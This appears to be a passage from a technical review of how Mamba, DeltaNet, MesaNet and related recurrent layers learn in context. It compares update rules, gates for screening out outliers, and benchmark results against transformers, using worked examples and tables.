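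The requirements for training are far less practical, because the theorem assumes training prompts with at least $r^3 d^8$ examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Oh and colleagues used $d = 32$, for which $d^8$ alone is more than a trillion, and their training prompts had 64 examples. Their experiments therefore test whether an ordinary network behaves similarly, not the theorem itself. They trained a standard 12-layer Mamba by the usual methods on the cubic target above, rescaled. Its error hardly changed when they halved $d$, but it rose when they doubled $r$ from 8 to 16. Mamba also outperformed a kernel method that received only the relevant entries, which suggests that Mamba was learning $\beta$ from the prompt and not just smoothing over nearby examples.

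### Gates that screen out bad examples

Oh and colleagues fixed the gate in their proof, whereas Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, trained it along with the other weights. Their task is classification with some corrupted examples. Each input contains one pattern that determines its label and one irrelevant pattern. Some inputs also contain an outlier pattern, and the labels of those inputs are unreliable. Their real-world example is an attack on a movie-review classifier in which every review that mentions James Bond is labeled "positive".

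A one-layer Mamba (again without its convolution) gives example $i$ the same weight as linear attention would, multiplied by a gate value

$$G_i = \sigma(w^\top p_i) \prod_{j > i} \big(1 - \sigma(w^\top p_j)\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the token and $w$ is a trained vector. The first factor controls how strongly the example enters the state, and the product describes how much later tokens erase it. Setting every $G_i$ to 1 gives plain linear attention, so comparing the two layers isolates the effect of the gate.

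Li and colleagues trained the Mamba and linear attention layers by stochastic gradient descent on prompts in which 60% of the examples were outliers with random labels. Each test prompt had 20 examples, and its outliers were new combinations of the training outliers. Mamba's classification error stayed below 1% even when nearly 80% of the examples were outliers, while linear attention failed once outliers were the majority. The theorem for Mamba guarantees success only up to 60% outliers in this setting. The gate also lengthens training in the proof, where the number of steps is larger for Mamba than for linear attention by a factor proportional to the length of the prompt.

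In the trained network, the gate values were close to zero for outliers, so those examples barely entered the state. For clean examples, the values fell roughly exponentially with distance from the query. If each clean example halves the weight of all earlier ones, even a very long prompt counts for only about three equally weighted examples. That is enough for this task, because one clean example with the same pattern as the query reveals the label, but it would be too few for regression with 20 unknowns. The same architecture can therefore learn very different rates of forgetting, and a Mamba layer does not in general compute Jiang and colleagues' fading average.

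Li and colleagues saw both effects on SST-2, a collection of movie-review sentences with sentiment labels, using three-layer networks. Six of the eight examples in each prompt contained the phrase "James Bond". With these outliers farthest from the query, Mamba classified 74.1% of the queries correctly, compared with 70.2% for linear attention. With the outliers closest to the query, Mamba's accuracy fell to 72.0%, while linear attention's barely changed, at 69.8%. Mamba's advantage is much smaller than on synthetic data, and it shrinks when the clean examples are older, as expected from the decay.

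The model learns to screen out bad examples during training, not in context. The proof requires test outliers to contain a positive combination of the outlier patterns from training, so the weights store what a bad example looks like, and the prompt supplies only the meaning of the good ones. The comparison is also with attention that has no softmax, and Li and colleagues note that large transformers can be robust to outliers too, given suitable training and prompts.

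### Counting and looking things up

Regression makes gradient descent a natural hypothesis because gradient descent is a standard way to solve it. Other tasks have other standard solutions. Bondaschi and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, trained Mamba on Markov chains, which are random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one or few before it. Every sequence had its own hidden probabilities. A single Mamba layer learned Laplacian smoothing, a method based on counting. For a chain that depends on one previous symbol, it estimates the probability that $b$ follows $a$ as

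$$\frac{n_{ab} + c}{n_a + kc}$$

where $n_{ab}$ is the number of times $b$ has followed $a$ so far, $n_a$ is the number of times anything has followed $a$, $k$ is the number of possible symbols, and $c$ is a small constant. With two symbols and $c = 1$, if $b$ has followed $a$ three times out of three, the estimate is $4/5$ rather than certainty. When all hidden probabilities are equally likely beforehand, this is the exact Bayesian prediction.

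The formula contains no gradient, but computing it takes much the same memory as a gradient step. If each symbol is represented by a vector with a single 1, the table of counts $n_{ab}$ is the sum of outer products of each symbol's vector with the previous symbol's, which is the sum that linear attention stores. The formula differs from a gradient step in that it also divides by $n_a$, so finding the sum alone inside a network would not show whether the network was counting or descending a gradient.

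Counting also requires combining each symbol with the one before it, which Mamba does with a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. Bondaschi and colleagues found that the Mamba layer depends on this convolution. It plays the same role as the copying layer in von Oswald and colleagues' transformers. The proofs by Jiang and colleagues, Oh and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all omit the convolution and supply each input already joined to its target. A Mamba model processing ordinary text would have to learn to join them. Oh and colleagues also point out that the Markov-chain theory does not guarantee that training will find the method. The theory shows that Mamba can represent the method, but the evidence that Mamba learns it is experimental.

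The gated linear recurrence that learned an exact gradient step on regression learned a different method on a lookup task. Zucchet and colleagues showed it eight pairs of symbols, with no symbol repeated, and then asked for the partner of one of them. Linear attention can solve this with its usual sum of products. The recurrent network instead assigned one memory unit to each possible answer and stored in it a number representing the symbol paired with that answer. It then scored each answer by the negative squared difference between the query's number and the stored number. If the symbols A, B and C have the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and the query is B, the answer paired with B scores 0 and the other two score −1, so the network picks the right answer. This method needs far fewer units than storing all the products, but it works only because no symbol appears in more than one pair. A version of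 the network with a side gate, which applies the query directly to the memory as Mamba's does, learned a function much closer to that of linear attention.

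## Layers designed to perform an optimization step

The Mamba layer that Jiang and colleagues analysed resembles online gradient descent, but it never computes the error between a prediction and its target. Some newer recurrent layers are designed to compute this error in their state update. Such a layer takes a gradient step at every token, even before training, so researchers don't need to search its trained weights for one. It is less clear how much a language model gains from this step and what it learns to use the step for.

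### One gradient step per token

Schlag and colleagues introduced DeltaNet in 2021. Its state is a matrix $S$, as in linear attention, but the layer treats this matrix as a temporary linear model that should turn each key into its value. The loss covers only the current token:

$$L_t(S) = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert S k_t - v_t \rVert^2$$

The gradient is $(S k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$, the error times the input that produced it. A step of size $\beta_t$ from the previous state gives

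$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff proposed in 1960. The layer computes $\beta_t$ from the current token, so it can learn more from some tokens than from others.

With inputs as keys, targets as values and a step size of 0.2, the updates on the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 5)$ are the online steps worked out earlier. The state moves to 0.4 and then to 2.08. If the examples are reversed, it ends at 2.00, whereas a batch step gives 1.2 in either order.

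The delta rule also edits a memory. It subtracts some of the state's current value for a key and writes the new value in its place. If the key has length one and $\beta_t$ is 1, the new value fully replaces the old one. Suppose a text gives a shop's opening time as 9 and later corrects it to 10, and the layer stores both numbers under the same key. Linear attention would return their sum, 19, while DeltaNet would return 10.

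A fixed-size state can store only a limited number of keys without interference. At most $d$ keys of dimension $d$ can be perpendicular to one another, so in a text of more than $d$ tokens some keys must overlap, and linear attention then returns a mixture of their values. The delta rule reduces this interference, but a single step usually doesn't remove it.

The length of the keys also affects stability, because each step multiplies the error on the current example by $1 - \beta_t \lVert k_t \rVert^2$. With a step size of 0.2, a key of length 4 would multiply the error by $-2.2$, so the layer would overshoot and end up with a larger error than it started with. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, rescale every key to length one for stability. With $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, a step then cannot overshoot.

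### Forgetting and smaller steps

The delta rule edits one association at a time, so DeltaNet cannot quickly clear its memory when a text changes subject. Mamba-2 can, because it multiplies its whole state by a factor $\alpha_t$ at each token, but it cannot erase one item selectively. Yang and colleagues combined the delta rule with this factor in Gated DeltaNet. In optimization terms, $\alpha_t$ is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a network's weights a little at every training step.

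Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Longhorn*, changed the step itself. Their layer chooses the state that solves a small optimization problem:

$$S_t = \arg\min_S \; \lVert S - S_{t-1} \rVert^2 + \beta_t \lVert S k_t - v_t \rVert^2$$

The first term keeps the new state close to the old one, and the second fits the current example. The exact solution is a delta-rule step whose size shrinks for long keys, so it can never overshoot. (In the full version, $\beta_t$ has a separate entry for each row of the state.)

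The table applies each update to the two examples, with $\beta_t = 0.2$ throughout and $\alpha_t = 0.9$ for Gated DeltaNet.

| Layer | State update | $(1,2)$, then $(2,5)$ | $(2,5)$, then $(1,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ | 12 (1.2 after scaling by 0.1) | 12 (1.2 after scaling by 0.1) |
| DeltaNet | $S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - S_{t-1} k_t) k_t^\top$ | 2.08 | 2.00 |
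| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t) k_t^\top$ | 2.07 | 1.84 |
| Longhorn | $S_t = S_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t (v_t - S_{t-1} k_t) k_t^\top$, with $\varepsilon_t = \dfrac{\beta_t}{1 + \beta_t k_t^\top k_t}$ | 1.30 | 1.26 |

Gated DeltaNet uses the reverse order. It first decays the weight from 2 to 1.8, which no longer fits $(1, 2)$, and then corrects it to 1.84.

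Linear attention belongs in this table only if we interpret "optimization step" loosely. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) derives it as gradient descent on a different loss, $-v_t^\top S k_t$, which falls as the state's output lines up with the value. The gradient of this loss is $-v_t k_t^\top$ whatever the state is, so each step adds a multiple of $v_t k_t^\top$ to the state. The loss has no minimum, because scaling up a state whose output aligns with the value always lowers it. Almost any rule that adds something to a memory is gradient descent on some loss, so this description is not very informative unless the loss involves an error that can reach zero.

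Longhorn raises a similar doubt. Its exact update multiplies the state by a full matrix, which is hard to compute for many tokens in parallel, so Liu and colleagues replaced the matrix with its diagonal. Each entry of the state then shrinks according to the size of the matching key entry, regardless of the prediction error. Suppose one row of the state is $(1, -1)$, the key is $(1, 1)$ and the target is 0. This row already predicts 0, so the exact update doesn't change it, but the approximate update with $\beta_t = 1$ shrinks both entries by a third.

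The version that Liu and colleagues trained is therefore closer to a fading average than its derivation suggests. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training text, it still outperformed Mamba, and they estimate that it learned 1.8 times as efficiently from each token. This supports the design, but doesn't necessarily show that it works because it solves the regression problem.

Yang and colleagues' retrieval tests show more directly what the error term and the decay contribute. They hid a key and its value in a long text and tested whether models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens, could retrieve the value. In 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, DeltaNet retrieved it 98.8% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%, because Mamba-2's state had decayed too far. In 4,000 tokens of real essays, where there is much more to store, DeltaNet dropped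 to 18.6%, while Mamba-2 scored 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%.

The differences were much smaller on six retrieval tasks with real documents, where Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6%, Mamba-2 29.8% and DeltaNet 26.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute the small gap to repetition errors, which small models make whatever their update rule. A transformer averaged 37.0%. Combining Gated DeltaNet with attention over a window of 2,048 tokens raised its average to 39.0%, and a version that also included Mamba-2 layers reached 40.1%.

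### Learning from a chunk of tokens

Sun and colleagues' test-time training layers extend the delta rule in two ways. First, the inner model can be a neural network $f_S$ with one small hidden layer instead of a matrix, so the layer minimizes $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_S(k) - v \rVert^2$ over that network's weights. These weights are the layer's state and change as the model processes its input, while the weights from ordinary training stay fixed. Second, the layer makes one batch update after each chunk of tokens. Yang and colleagues describe this chunking as a workaround, because a nonlinear inner model would otherwise force the layer to process tokens one after another. With a linear inner model and chunks of one token, the layer is DeltaNet. If both examples were in the same chunk and their gradients were averaged, the layer would take the batch step to 1.2, regardless of the examples' order.

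Titans, by Behrouz and colleagues, optimizes the same kind of nonlinear inner model on the same kind of error, again after each chunk. It adds momentum, which repeats part of the previous step in each new one, and weight decay, which lets old information fade. In the simplest case, the inner model is linear, each chunk is one token and there is no decay. If each step repeats half of the previous one, the first step is still 0.4, but the second is $1.68 + 0.2 = 1.88$, and the weight ends at 2.28 instead of 2.08. Momentum speeds up learning when successive examples change the weight in the same direction, as these do. Atlas, a follow-up by Behrouz and colleagues, replaces the chunk with a sliding window, so that each update uses the most recent tokens.

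### Solving the whole problem at every token

The mesa-layer, which von Oswald and colleagues introduced in their *Uncovering* paper, uses every token so far and does not stop at one step. At each token it finds the matrix that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert v_i - \Phi k_i \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda} \lVert \Phi \rVert^2$$

This is ridge regression from keys to values, with a penalty of $1/\lambda$ on large weights. The solution depends on the tokens only through two running sums, so the layer can discard the tokens themselves:

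$$\Phi_t = \Big(\sum_{i} v_i k_i^\top\Big) R_t, \qquad R_t = \Big(\sum_{i} k_i k_i^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1}$$

GRIL accumulates the same two sums but takes gradient steps on them. The mesa-layer instead uses recursive least squares, updating the inverse $R_t$ with the Sherman–Morrison formula, as in Akyürek and colleagues' construction. With a penalty of 1, it gives the same weight of 2 for the two examples. The order of the examples doesn't affect the result. If the penalty is very large, $R_t$ stays close to its starting value, and the layer becomes linear attention up to a scaling factor.

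Von Oswald and colleagues built the layer partly to test their account of transformers. If a deep transformer approximates least squares step by step, a layer that computes the exact solution should match or beat it. On sequences from linear dynamical systems, a single mesa-layer beat six layers of linear attention. The most accurate model they tried had two layers, a softmax attention layer to copy tokens and then a mesa-layer, and ordinary transformers approached its accuracy as they got deeper. This fits their account but isn't strong evidence for it, because regularized least squares is close to the best possible method on those sequences. Any transformer that predicted them well would approach the same accuracy, whatever algorithm it used.

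The layer was impractical for language. Each inverse depends on the one before, so training has to process text one token at a time. Adding a forget gate also makes the calculation unstable, because recursive least squares folds the penalty into the running inverse, and the gate fades the penalty along with the old examples. In a test of models with 400 million weights, training was about ten times slower than with the redesigned layer of *MesaNet*, and perplexity was about 3.2 points worse.

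*MesaNet* keeps the two sums separate from the penalty. With a forget gate $\gamma_t$ and an input gate $\beta_t$, the layer computes

$$G_t = \beta_t\, v_t k_t^\top + \gamma_t\, G_{t-1}, \qquad H_t = \beta_t\, k_t k_t^\top + \gamma_t\, H_{t-1}, \qquad o_t = G_t\,(H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t$$

where $\Lambda$ is a fixed penalty that training sets. The layer does not compute the inverse. It looks for the vector $q^*$ that satisfies $(H_t + \Lambda)\,q^* = q_t$, using the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess by repeated multiplication with $H_t$. For the two examples with no forgetting, input gates of 1 and a penalty of 1, $G$ is 12 and $H$ is 5, so the equation for a query of 3 is $6q^* = 3$. This gives $q^* = 0.5$ and a prediction of $12 \times 0.5 = 6$. Each of these multiplications has the same form as a linear attention layer, so existing code can run it on many tokens in parallel.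 With no solver steps at all, the layer is gated linear attention.

### How MesaNet compares

Von Oswald and colleagues trained billion-parameter versions of MesaNet and competing models on the same 50 billion tokens, in the same order. They changed only the layer that mixes information between tokens and tuned the learning rate separately for each model. They criticize Yang and colleagues for using a single learning rate for all models, which may have favoured some of them. In Yang and colleagues' results, Gated DeltaNet had lower perplexity than a transformer on Wikipedia text (16.42 against 18.53). With tuned learning rates, the two were much closer.

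The table gives perplexity on short passages (LAMBADA, 78 tokens on average) and on long government reports, along with accuracy at finding facts in a prompt and at unscrambling words after 100 examples. The windowed transformer can attend only to the last 1,024 tokens.

| Model | LAMBADA perplexity | GovReport perplexity | Recall from prompt (%) | Word unscrambling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 28.02 | 10.42 | 37.67 | 4.19 |
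| DeltaNet | 27.08 | 10.02 | 40.46 | 7.93 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 26.79 | 9.88 | 39.54 | 8.90 |
| MesaNet | 26.78 | 9.80 | 41.79 | 10.10 |
| Windowed transformer | 27.22 | 9.79 | 40.84 | 6.66 |
| Transformer | 27.16 | 9.69 | 52.27 | 6.98 |

Averaged over six collections of text, MesaNet matched the transformer and had lower perplexity than all the purely recurrent models from earlier work, though its perplexity was only slightly lower than Gated DeltaNet's (13.79 compared with 13.87). Solving the regression problem almost exactly, instead of taking one step per token, made little difference to ordinary prediction. It mattered more in the tasks that depend on the prompt, though the transformer was still more than ten points better at recall.

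The comparison also depends on the position in the text. Most of the recurrent models predicted the first 64 or so tokens better than the transformer and fell behind later. MesaNet kept its lead past 512 tokens, but eventually lost it too. On texts of up to 32,000 tokens, far longer than those in training, the transformer, Mamba-2 and DeltaNet failed badly. MesaNet performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet, but so did the windowed transformer, which attends only to the last 1,024 tokens.

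The results on learning from examples are mixed. MesaNet unscrambled more words than the transformer, but still only 10%. The transformer was better at translation with 50 examples in the prompt. Among models with 400 million weights, it scored 5.89 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and MesaNet scored 3.83.

Von Oswald and colleagues also found that some popular benchmarks reveal little about how well a model uses its context. On one group of common-sense reasoning tests, a transformer with a window of four tokens averaged 49.6%, while the full transformer averaged 51.6% and MesaNet 50.5%. Models can apparently answer many of these questions from nearby words, so similar scores don't mean that two models use their context equally well.

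MesaNet's main disadvantage is how much computation its solver needs. The solver ran 30 steps per token in the main experiments, and the layer's operation count grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Letting the solver stop once its answer was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine steps without hurting performance.

### Delta-rule layers in released models

Some very large language models now use delta-rule layers alongside attention. In July 2026, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. The launch post by Kimi (2026) describes it as built on Kimi Delta Attention, a layer from the earlier *Kimi Linear* that refines the gated delta rule. The *Kimi Linear* design uses three of these layers for every layer of ordinary global attention, and its trained models have been released. *Kimi Linear* reports that this mixture outperformed full attention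 in training runs of 1.4 trillion tokens.

K3 has nearly the same proportions. According to SGLang's guide to running the model, *Kimi K3*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use global attention, so about 74% are delta-rule layers. SemiAnalysis gives the same count from the model card and reports from the configuration file that every fourth layer up to layer 92 uses global attention, as does the final layer, 93. Kimi reports that K3 uses computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but this gain comes from several architectural changes and better training data, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the delta rule.

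*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, lists Qwen3-Next and MiniMax M1 as similar hybrids of linear and standard attention. However, hybrid models do not necessarily use the delta rule. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier hybrid that combines attention with Mamba-2, whose update has no error term.

### Built-in and learned inner optimization

A DeltaNet layer is designed to contain a linear inner model that takes one gradient step per token on a squared-error loss. Training sets the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, and the weights that produce the step size, but cannot change this design. It therefore determines what the inner model predicts, from what inputs, and how quickly it learns. The linear attention layers in the regression experiments, by contrast, learned to take a gradient step only through training on varied tasks.

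In *Uncovering*, von Oswald and colleagues call DeltaNet "hardwired" to take its optimization step and use "mesa-optimizer" for a mechanism that a model acquires through training. They later described MesaNet as an intermediate case, in which the model learns its objectives, but not its optimizers, through training. This slightly overstates the role of training, which sets only the keys, values and penalties in an objective whose form is fixed.

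The boundary between the two labels is also less sharp for linear attention. A linear attention layer always sums products of values and keys. In the regression experiments, training made this sum useful by putting the inputs in the keys and the targets in the values and finding a good scale. A deep softmax transformer also has to learn to pair up tokens and coordinate several layers before anything like an optimization algorithm appears.

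A network with a built-in optimization step may still learn in context in some other way. DeltaNet reduces the error in recalling values from keys. This is the error on the user's task only if earlier layers have put the task's inputs into the keys and its answers into the values. The same layer could instead serve as a lookup table while a different procedure, spread over many layers, learns the task. Kimi K3's design therefore shows that most of its layers correct their memories by the delta rule, but not that K3 learns new tasks in context by gradient descent.

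In a trained MesaNet, von Oswald and colleagues found two groups of heads in almost every layer. For one or two heads per layer, the equations got harder to solve as the text grew longer, and the solver needed more steps. For the rest, the equations stayed easy. The easiest case is when $H_t + \Lambda$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. The solver then only rescales the query, and the head does the same job as gated linear attention. After training, many of the built-in solvers may therefore do little more than this rescaling.

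## Where attention and recurrence differ on the same tasks

Transformers and recurrent models fit a linear model to the examples in a prompt about equally well. Transformers do better when a task depends on one particular item from earlier in the input, because attention keeps every item and a recurrent model keeps only a fixed-size summary.

### Mamba and transformers on nine tasks

Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, trained transformers and Mamba from scratch on nine tasks, with a separate network for each. They compared networks with similar numbers of weights at equal amounts of training computation. Eight tasks follow the format of Garg and colleagues, in which the model sees examples of a hidden function and then a new input. In the ninth, associative recall, the model sees 32 pairs of random vectors and must then produce the partners of several of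 them.

In the table, "good" means the model matched the best models, and "behind" means it learned the task but less well than the others. MambaFormer is a hybrid that alternates attention and Mamba blocks.

| Task | Transformer | Mamba | MambaFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Good | Good | Good |
| Linear regression with 3 nonzero weights out of 20 | Good | Good | Good |
| Random two-layer neural network | Good | Good | Good |
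| Decision tree | Good | Behind | Good |
| Regression with 50% outliers that vary | Good | Behind | Good |
| Regression with 90% identical outliers | Behind | Good | Good |
| Product of two hidden entries (sparse parity) | Fails | Good | Good |
| Neural network with its intermediate values shown | Good | Good | Good |
| Associative recall | Good | Fails | Good |

Park and colleagues also tested a version of Mamba with fixed matrices instead of input-dependent ones. On linear regression it was only slightly worse than Mamba, and far better than the older S4, which also has fixed matrices but lacks Mamba's gates and block structure. Grazzi and colleagues had suspected that the fixed matrices caused S4's poor results on regression. The comparison suggests that the lack of gates was the cause, which fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that a recurrent layer needs some way to multiply targets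 by inputs. Input-dependent matrices made more difference on the neural network and decision tree tasks.

The two outlier tasks favour different architectures, plausibly because only one has outliers that the model can learn during training. In the 90% version, every outlier is the same dummy pair, so training can encode it in Mamba's gates, as in Li and colleagues' proof. In the 50% version, the outliers are built from directions perpendicular to the hidden weight vector and change with every prompt, so the model has to use the prompt itself to work out which examples to ignore.

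Sparse parity is the one task the transformer failed to learn. Each input is a list of ten entries, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of two of them. The model has to infer which two from the examples. Transformers did no better than guessing, even with 24 layers and a million training steps, while a two-layer Mamba solved the task. A transformer could in principle solve it too. There are only 45 possible pairs, so an MLP could compute all the products and attention could fit a linear model to them. Training probably fails to find this solution. When Park and colleagues put a single Mamba block in front of a transformer, the combined model learned the task almost as quickly as Mamba did.

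In an associative recall test with 16 queries and an embedding size of 128, Mamba's mean squared error was 0.15, while every network with attention stayed below 0.0001. One of those networks was a Mamba model with a single attention layer in the middle.

MambaFormer did well on all nine tasks, but its advantage depends on the benchmark. On RegBench, where each prompt contains strings from a new random grammar, MambaFormer reached 99.8% accuracy after 15 passes through the training data, while Mamba reached 69.4%. After 120 passes, Mamba had 87.8% and the transformer had 98.9%. On the synthetic text of Xie and colleagues, however, MambaFormer scored lowest, at 79.6%, against 84.2% for the transformer, 87.1% for Mamba and 96.4% for an LSTM. The uncertainty on these four figures is several percentage points, except for the LSTM's.

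### In-context learning without attention

*Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) compared thirteen architectures: two transformers, three older recurrent networks, two convolutional networks and six newer designs, including Mamba. In the easiest settings, all of them learned linear regression, associative recall and classification in context.

The differences between architectures grew as the tasks got harder. On the hardest version of linear regression, only Mamba, RetNet (a form of linear attention with decay) and the two transformers matched ridge regression after 31 examples, the most used in training. All four quickly got worse with longer prompts. The LSTM and the GRU held up surprisingly well on those prompts, but only with a few lucky combinations of training settings.

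Lee and colleagues also tested whether networks learn in context or memorize when either method would work. They trained the networks to label handwritten characters. In most prompts, the character to be labeled also appeared three times with its label, so a network could either read the label from the prompt or memorize it in its weights. When every training prompt had such repeats, RetNet, S4, the convolutional networks and the older recurrent networks mostly memorized. RetNet learned in context in only 2 of 108 training runs, even though it had been among the best at regression. An architecture can therefore learn well in context when the task requires it but rarely do so when another solution is available.

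Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, trained a plain MLP, which has neither attention nor recurrence and receives the whole prompt as one list of numbers. With enough training computation, both the MLP and a transformer came close to the best possible error on linear regression with inputs of length 8. Both networks picked the best match among their training tasks when there were few of them, and switched to ridge regression when there were many.

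The plain MLP failed at regression when prompts had more than 26 examples, with its error approaching that of always predicting zero. An MLP-Mixer, which applies one MLP across positions and another across the entries of each token, did not have this problem. So neither attention nor recurrence is necessary for fitting a linear model in context. Tong and Pehlevan did not examine how their networks fit the model.

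### Splitting regression into three jobs

These experiments show where the architectures differ, but each task requires several abilities at once. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz separate these abilities mathematically in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, a preprint from September 2026. They used AI tools to help with the proofs, which they say they checked.

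They start from in-context linear regression and allow each answer to depend on an earlier input:

$$y_s = x_{\rho(s)}^\top \theta + \varepsilon_s$$

Here $\theta$ is the hidden weight vector, $\varepsilon_s$ is noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho(s)$ is the position of the input that produced the answer at step $s$. The ideal Bayesian prediction for the next answer is

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = x_{\rho(t+1)}^\top \hat\theta_t, \qquad \hat\theta_t = \Big(\sigma^2 \Sigma_\theta^{-1} + \sum_{s \le t} x_{\rho(s)} x_{\rho(s)}^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_{s \le t} x_{\rho(s)}\, y_s$$

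where $\Sigma_\theta$ is the covariance of the hidden weights. This is a form of ridge regression. To compute it, a model has to pair each answer with the right input, combine the pairs into an estimate of $\theta$, and find the input to which the estimate now applies. Arda and colleagues call these jobs evidence assembly, belief maintenance and addressing.

The measure of performance here is regret, which is a model's total squared error over $T$ predictions minus that of the ideal predictor. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average excess error per prediction shrinks towards zero, but if it grows like $T$, that average stays above zero.

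### Maintaining an estimate

In ordinary in-context regression, each input arrives together with its answer, so only the estimate matters. Arda and colleagues compare one layer of linear attention over a limited window with one recurrent layer whose update is fixed. Both give each past example a weight that depends only on how long ago it appeared. For large $T$, the lowest regret that each can achieve is approximately

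$$\text{recurrent: } \; \zeta\sqrt{T}, \qquad\qquad \text{attention: } \; \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}}\,\bar\zeta\,\sqrt{T}$$

The constants $\zeta$ and $\bar\zeta$ depend on how much of the signal lies in each direction of the input. If direction $i$ contributes variance $\lambda_i$ and $v_i = \lambda_i + \sum_j \lambda_j + \sigma^2$, then $\zeta = \sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i v_i}$ and $\bar\zeta = \sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i \sum_i v_i}$, which is at least $\zeta$. No weighting that depends only on an example's age can improve on the recurrent layer's figure.

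With a single unknown weight and both variances equal to 1, the two constants are the same, and the layers' regrets differ only by the factor $2/\sqrt{3}$. Over 10,000 predictions, the recurrent layer's regret is about 173 and attention's is about 200. Attention's best window covers 300 examples. It could average over all 10,000, but each would then have a weight of about 1/10,000, and the estimate would stay close to zero until most of the examples had arrived. A short window fixes the slow start but makes the estimate noisier. The recurrent layer's fading weights give the estimate a faster start for the same amount of noise. With several unknown weights, the recurrent layer can also use a different rate of fading for each direction, whereas attention has one window for all of them.

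Jiang and colleagues calculated the opposite ranking, with linear attention slightly ahead of their fading Mamba layer. The ranking depends on which predictions are scored. They scored only the final prediction in prompts of a known length, so a slow start did not affect the score and equal weights were best.

Practical networks are not bound by this limit. Dividing by the number of examples so far makes a layer's weights depend on more than age, and adding layers also removes the restriction. The result may still indicate which weighting a network learns most easily. Arda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and a one-layer Mamba-2 on two problems, one where the ideal method weights all past observations equally and one where it gives older observations less weight. Mamba-2's regret was 1.9 times the transformer's on the equal-weights problem, while the transformer's was 4.3 times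 Mamba-2's on the other.

They then started each network from weights that favoured the other kind of averaging. This largely closed both gaps without any change to the architectures. Each network can represent both kinds of averaging, and the gaps come from what it learns when training starts from ordinary random weights.

### When answers arrive late

Suppose instead that every answer arrives $K$ steps after its input. A model must then pair each input with its answer before it can estimate anything. One layer of linear attention cannot do this at any width, and its regret grows linearly with $T$. With two layers, the first can pair inputs with answers and the second can fit a predictor to the pairs, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction with separate tokens. A single recurrent layer is enough if it has a short convolution that spans $K+1$ tokens.

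With these additions, both families reach regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ (for attention, only if the lag is not too long), but they need different amounts of memory. The recurrent model stores its estimate and the last $K$ tokens. Attention uses the same window for reaching back and for averaging, so the window must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ for any fixed number of layers, with or without softmax. If $T$, the number of predictions, rises a hundredfold, attention must store about ten times as many tokens, while the recurrent model's memory stays the same.

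Arda and colleagues tested this on a harder, nonlinear problem, in which a model predicts the rewards of 30 options and sees each outcome 16 steps late. They scored models from 0 (ignoring the history) to 1 (the ideal predictor) and counted 0.8 or higher as success. For each network size, they kept the best of several training runs. As predicted, two-layer transformers improved only when their first layer could see at least 17 tokens, and Mamba-2 only when its convolution was at least 17 tokens wide. Among the successful models, the transformer that used the least memory still used 5.2 times as much as the Mamba-2 that used the least.

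A second Mamba-2 layer did not make a shorter convolution sufficient, although two simpler recurrent layers had managed this on the linear task.

### Finding an item by its label

In the third setting, the lag varies. Each input comes with one of $R$ labels, and each answer depends on the input that last appeared with the same label. The labels arrive in a new random order every cycle, so no fixed offset can locate the right input. The labels are also short vectors, with length proportional to $\log R$, so they overlap.

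A rough match between labels is good enough for estimating $\theta$. If a layer sometimes pairs an answer with an unrelated input, the wrong products average out over many examples. But the prediction requires one specific past input, and if the layer retrieves a blend of several, the error doesn't average out.

Softmax can make this selection even with short labels because it exaggerates differences between scores. If the correct label scores 30 and the others score at most 10, the correct item gets at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the weight of any other. For inputs of fixed length, Arda and colleagues construct a two-layer softmax network that has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ with a width of order $\log R$. Linear attention with a fixed number of layers fails at any width. Its output is a polynomial of limited degree in the entries of the requested label, and when the label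 has length $\log R$, this polynomial has too few terms to tell $R$ items apart. Recurrent layers whose gates are linear in the input fail for the same reason.

A recurrent model with sigmoid gates can succeed by keeping the candidates in separate parts of its state. The state size must then be at least order $R/\log R$, and a construction with order $R$ works. Doubling the number of labels therefore adds only a constant to the width attention needs but roughly doubles the size of the recurrent state. The lower bound also covers networks whose first layer uses the delta rule, if the later layers have fixed updates.

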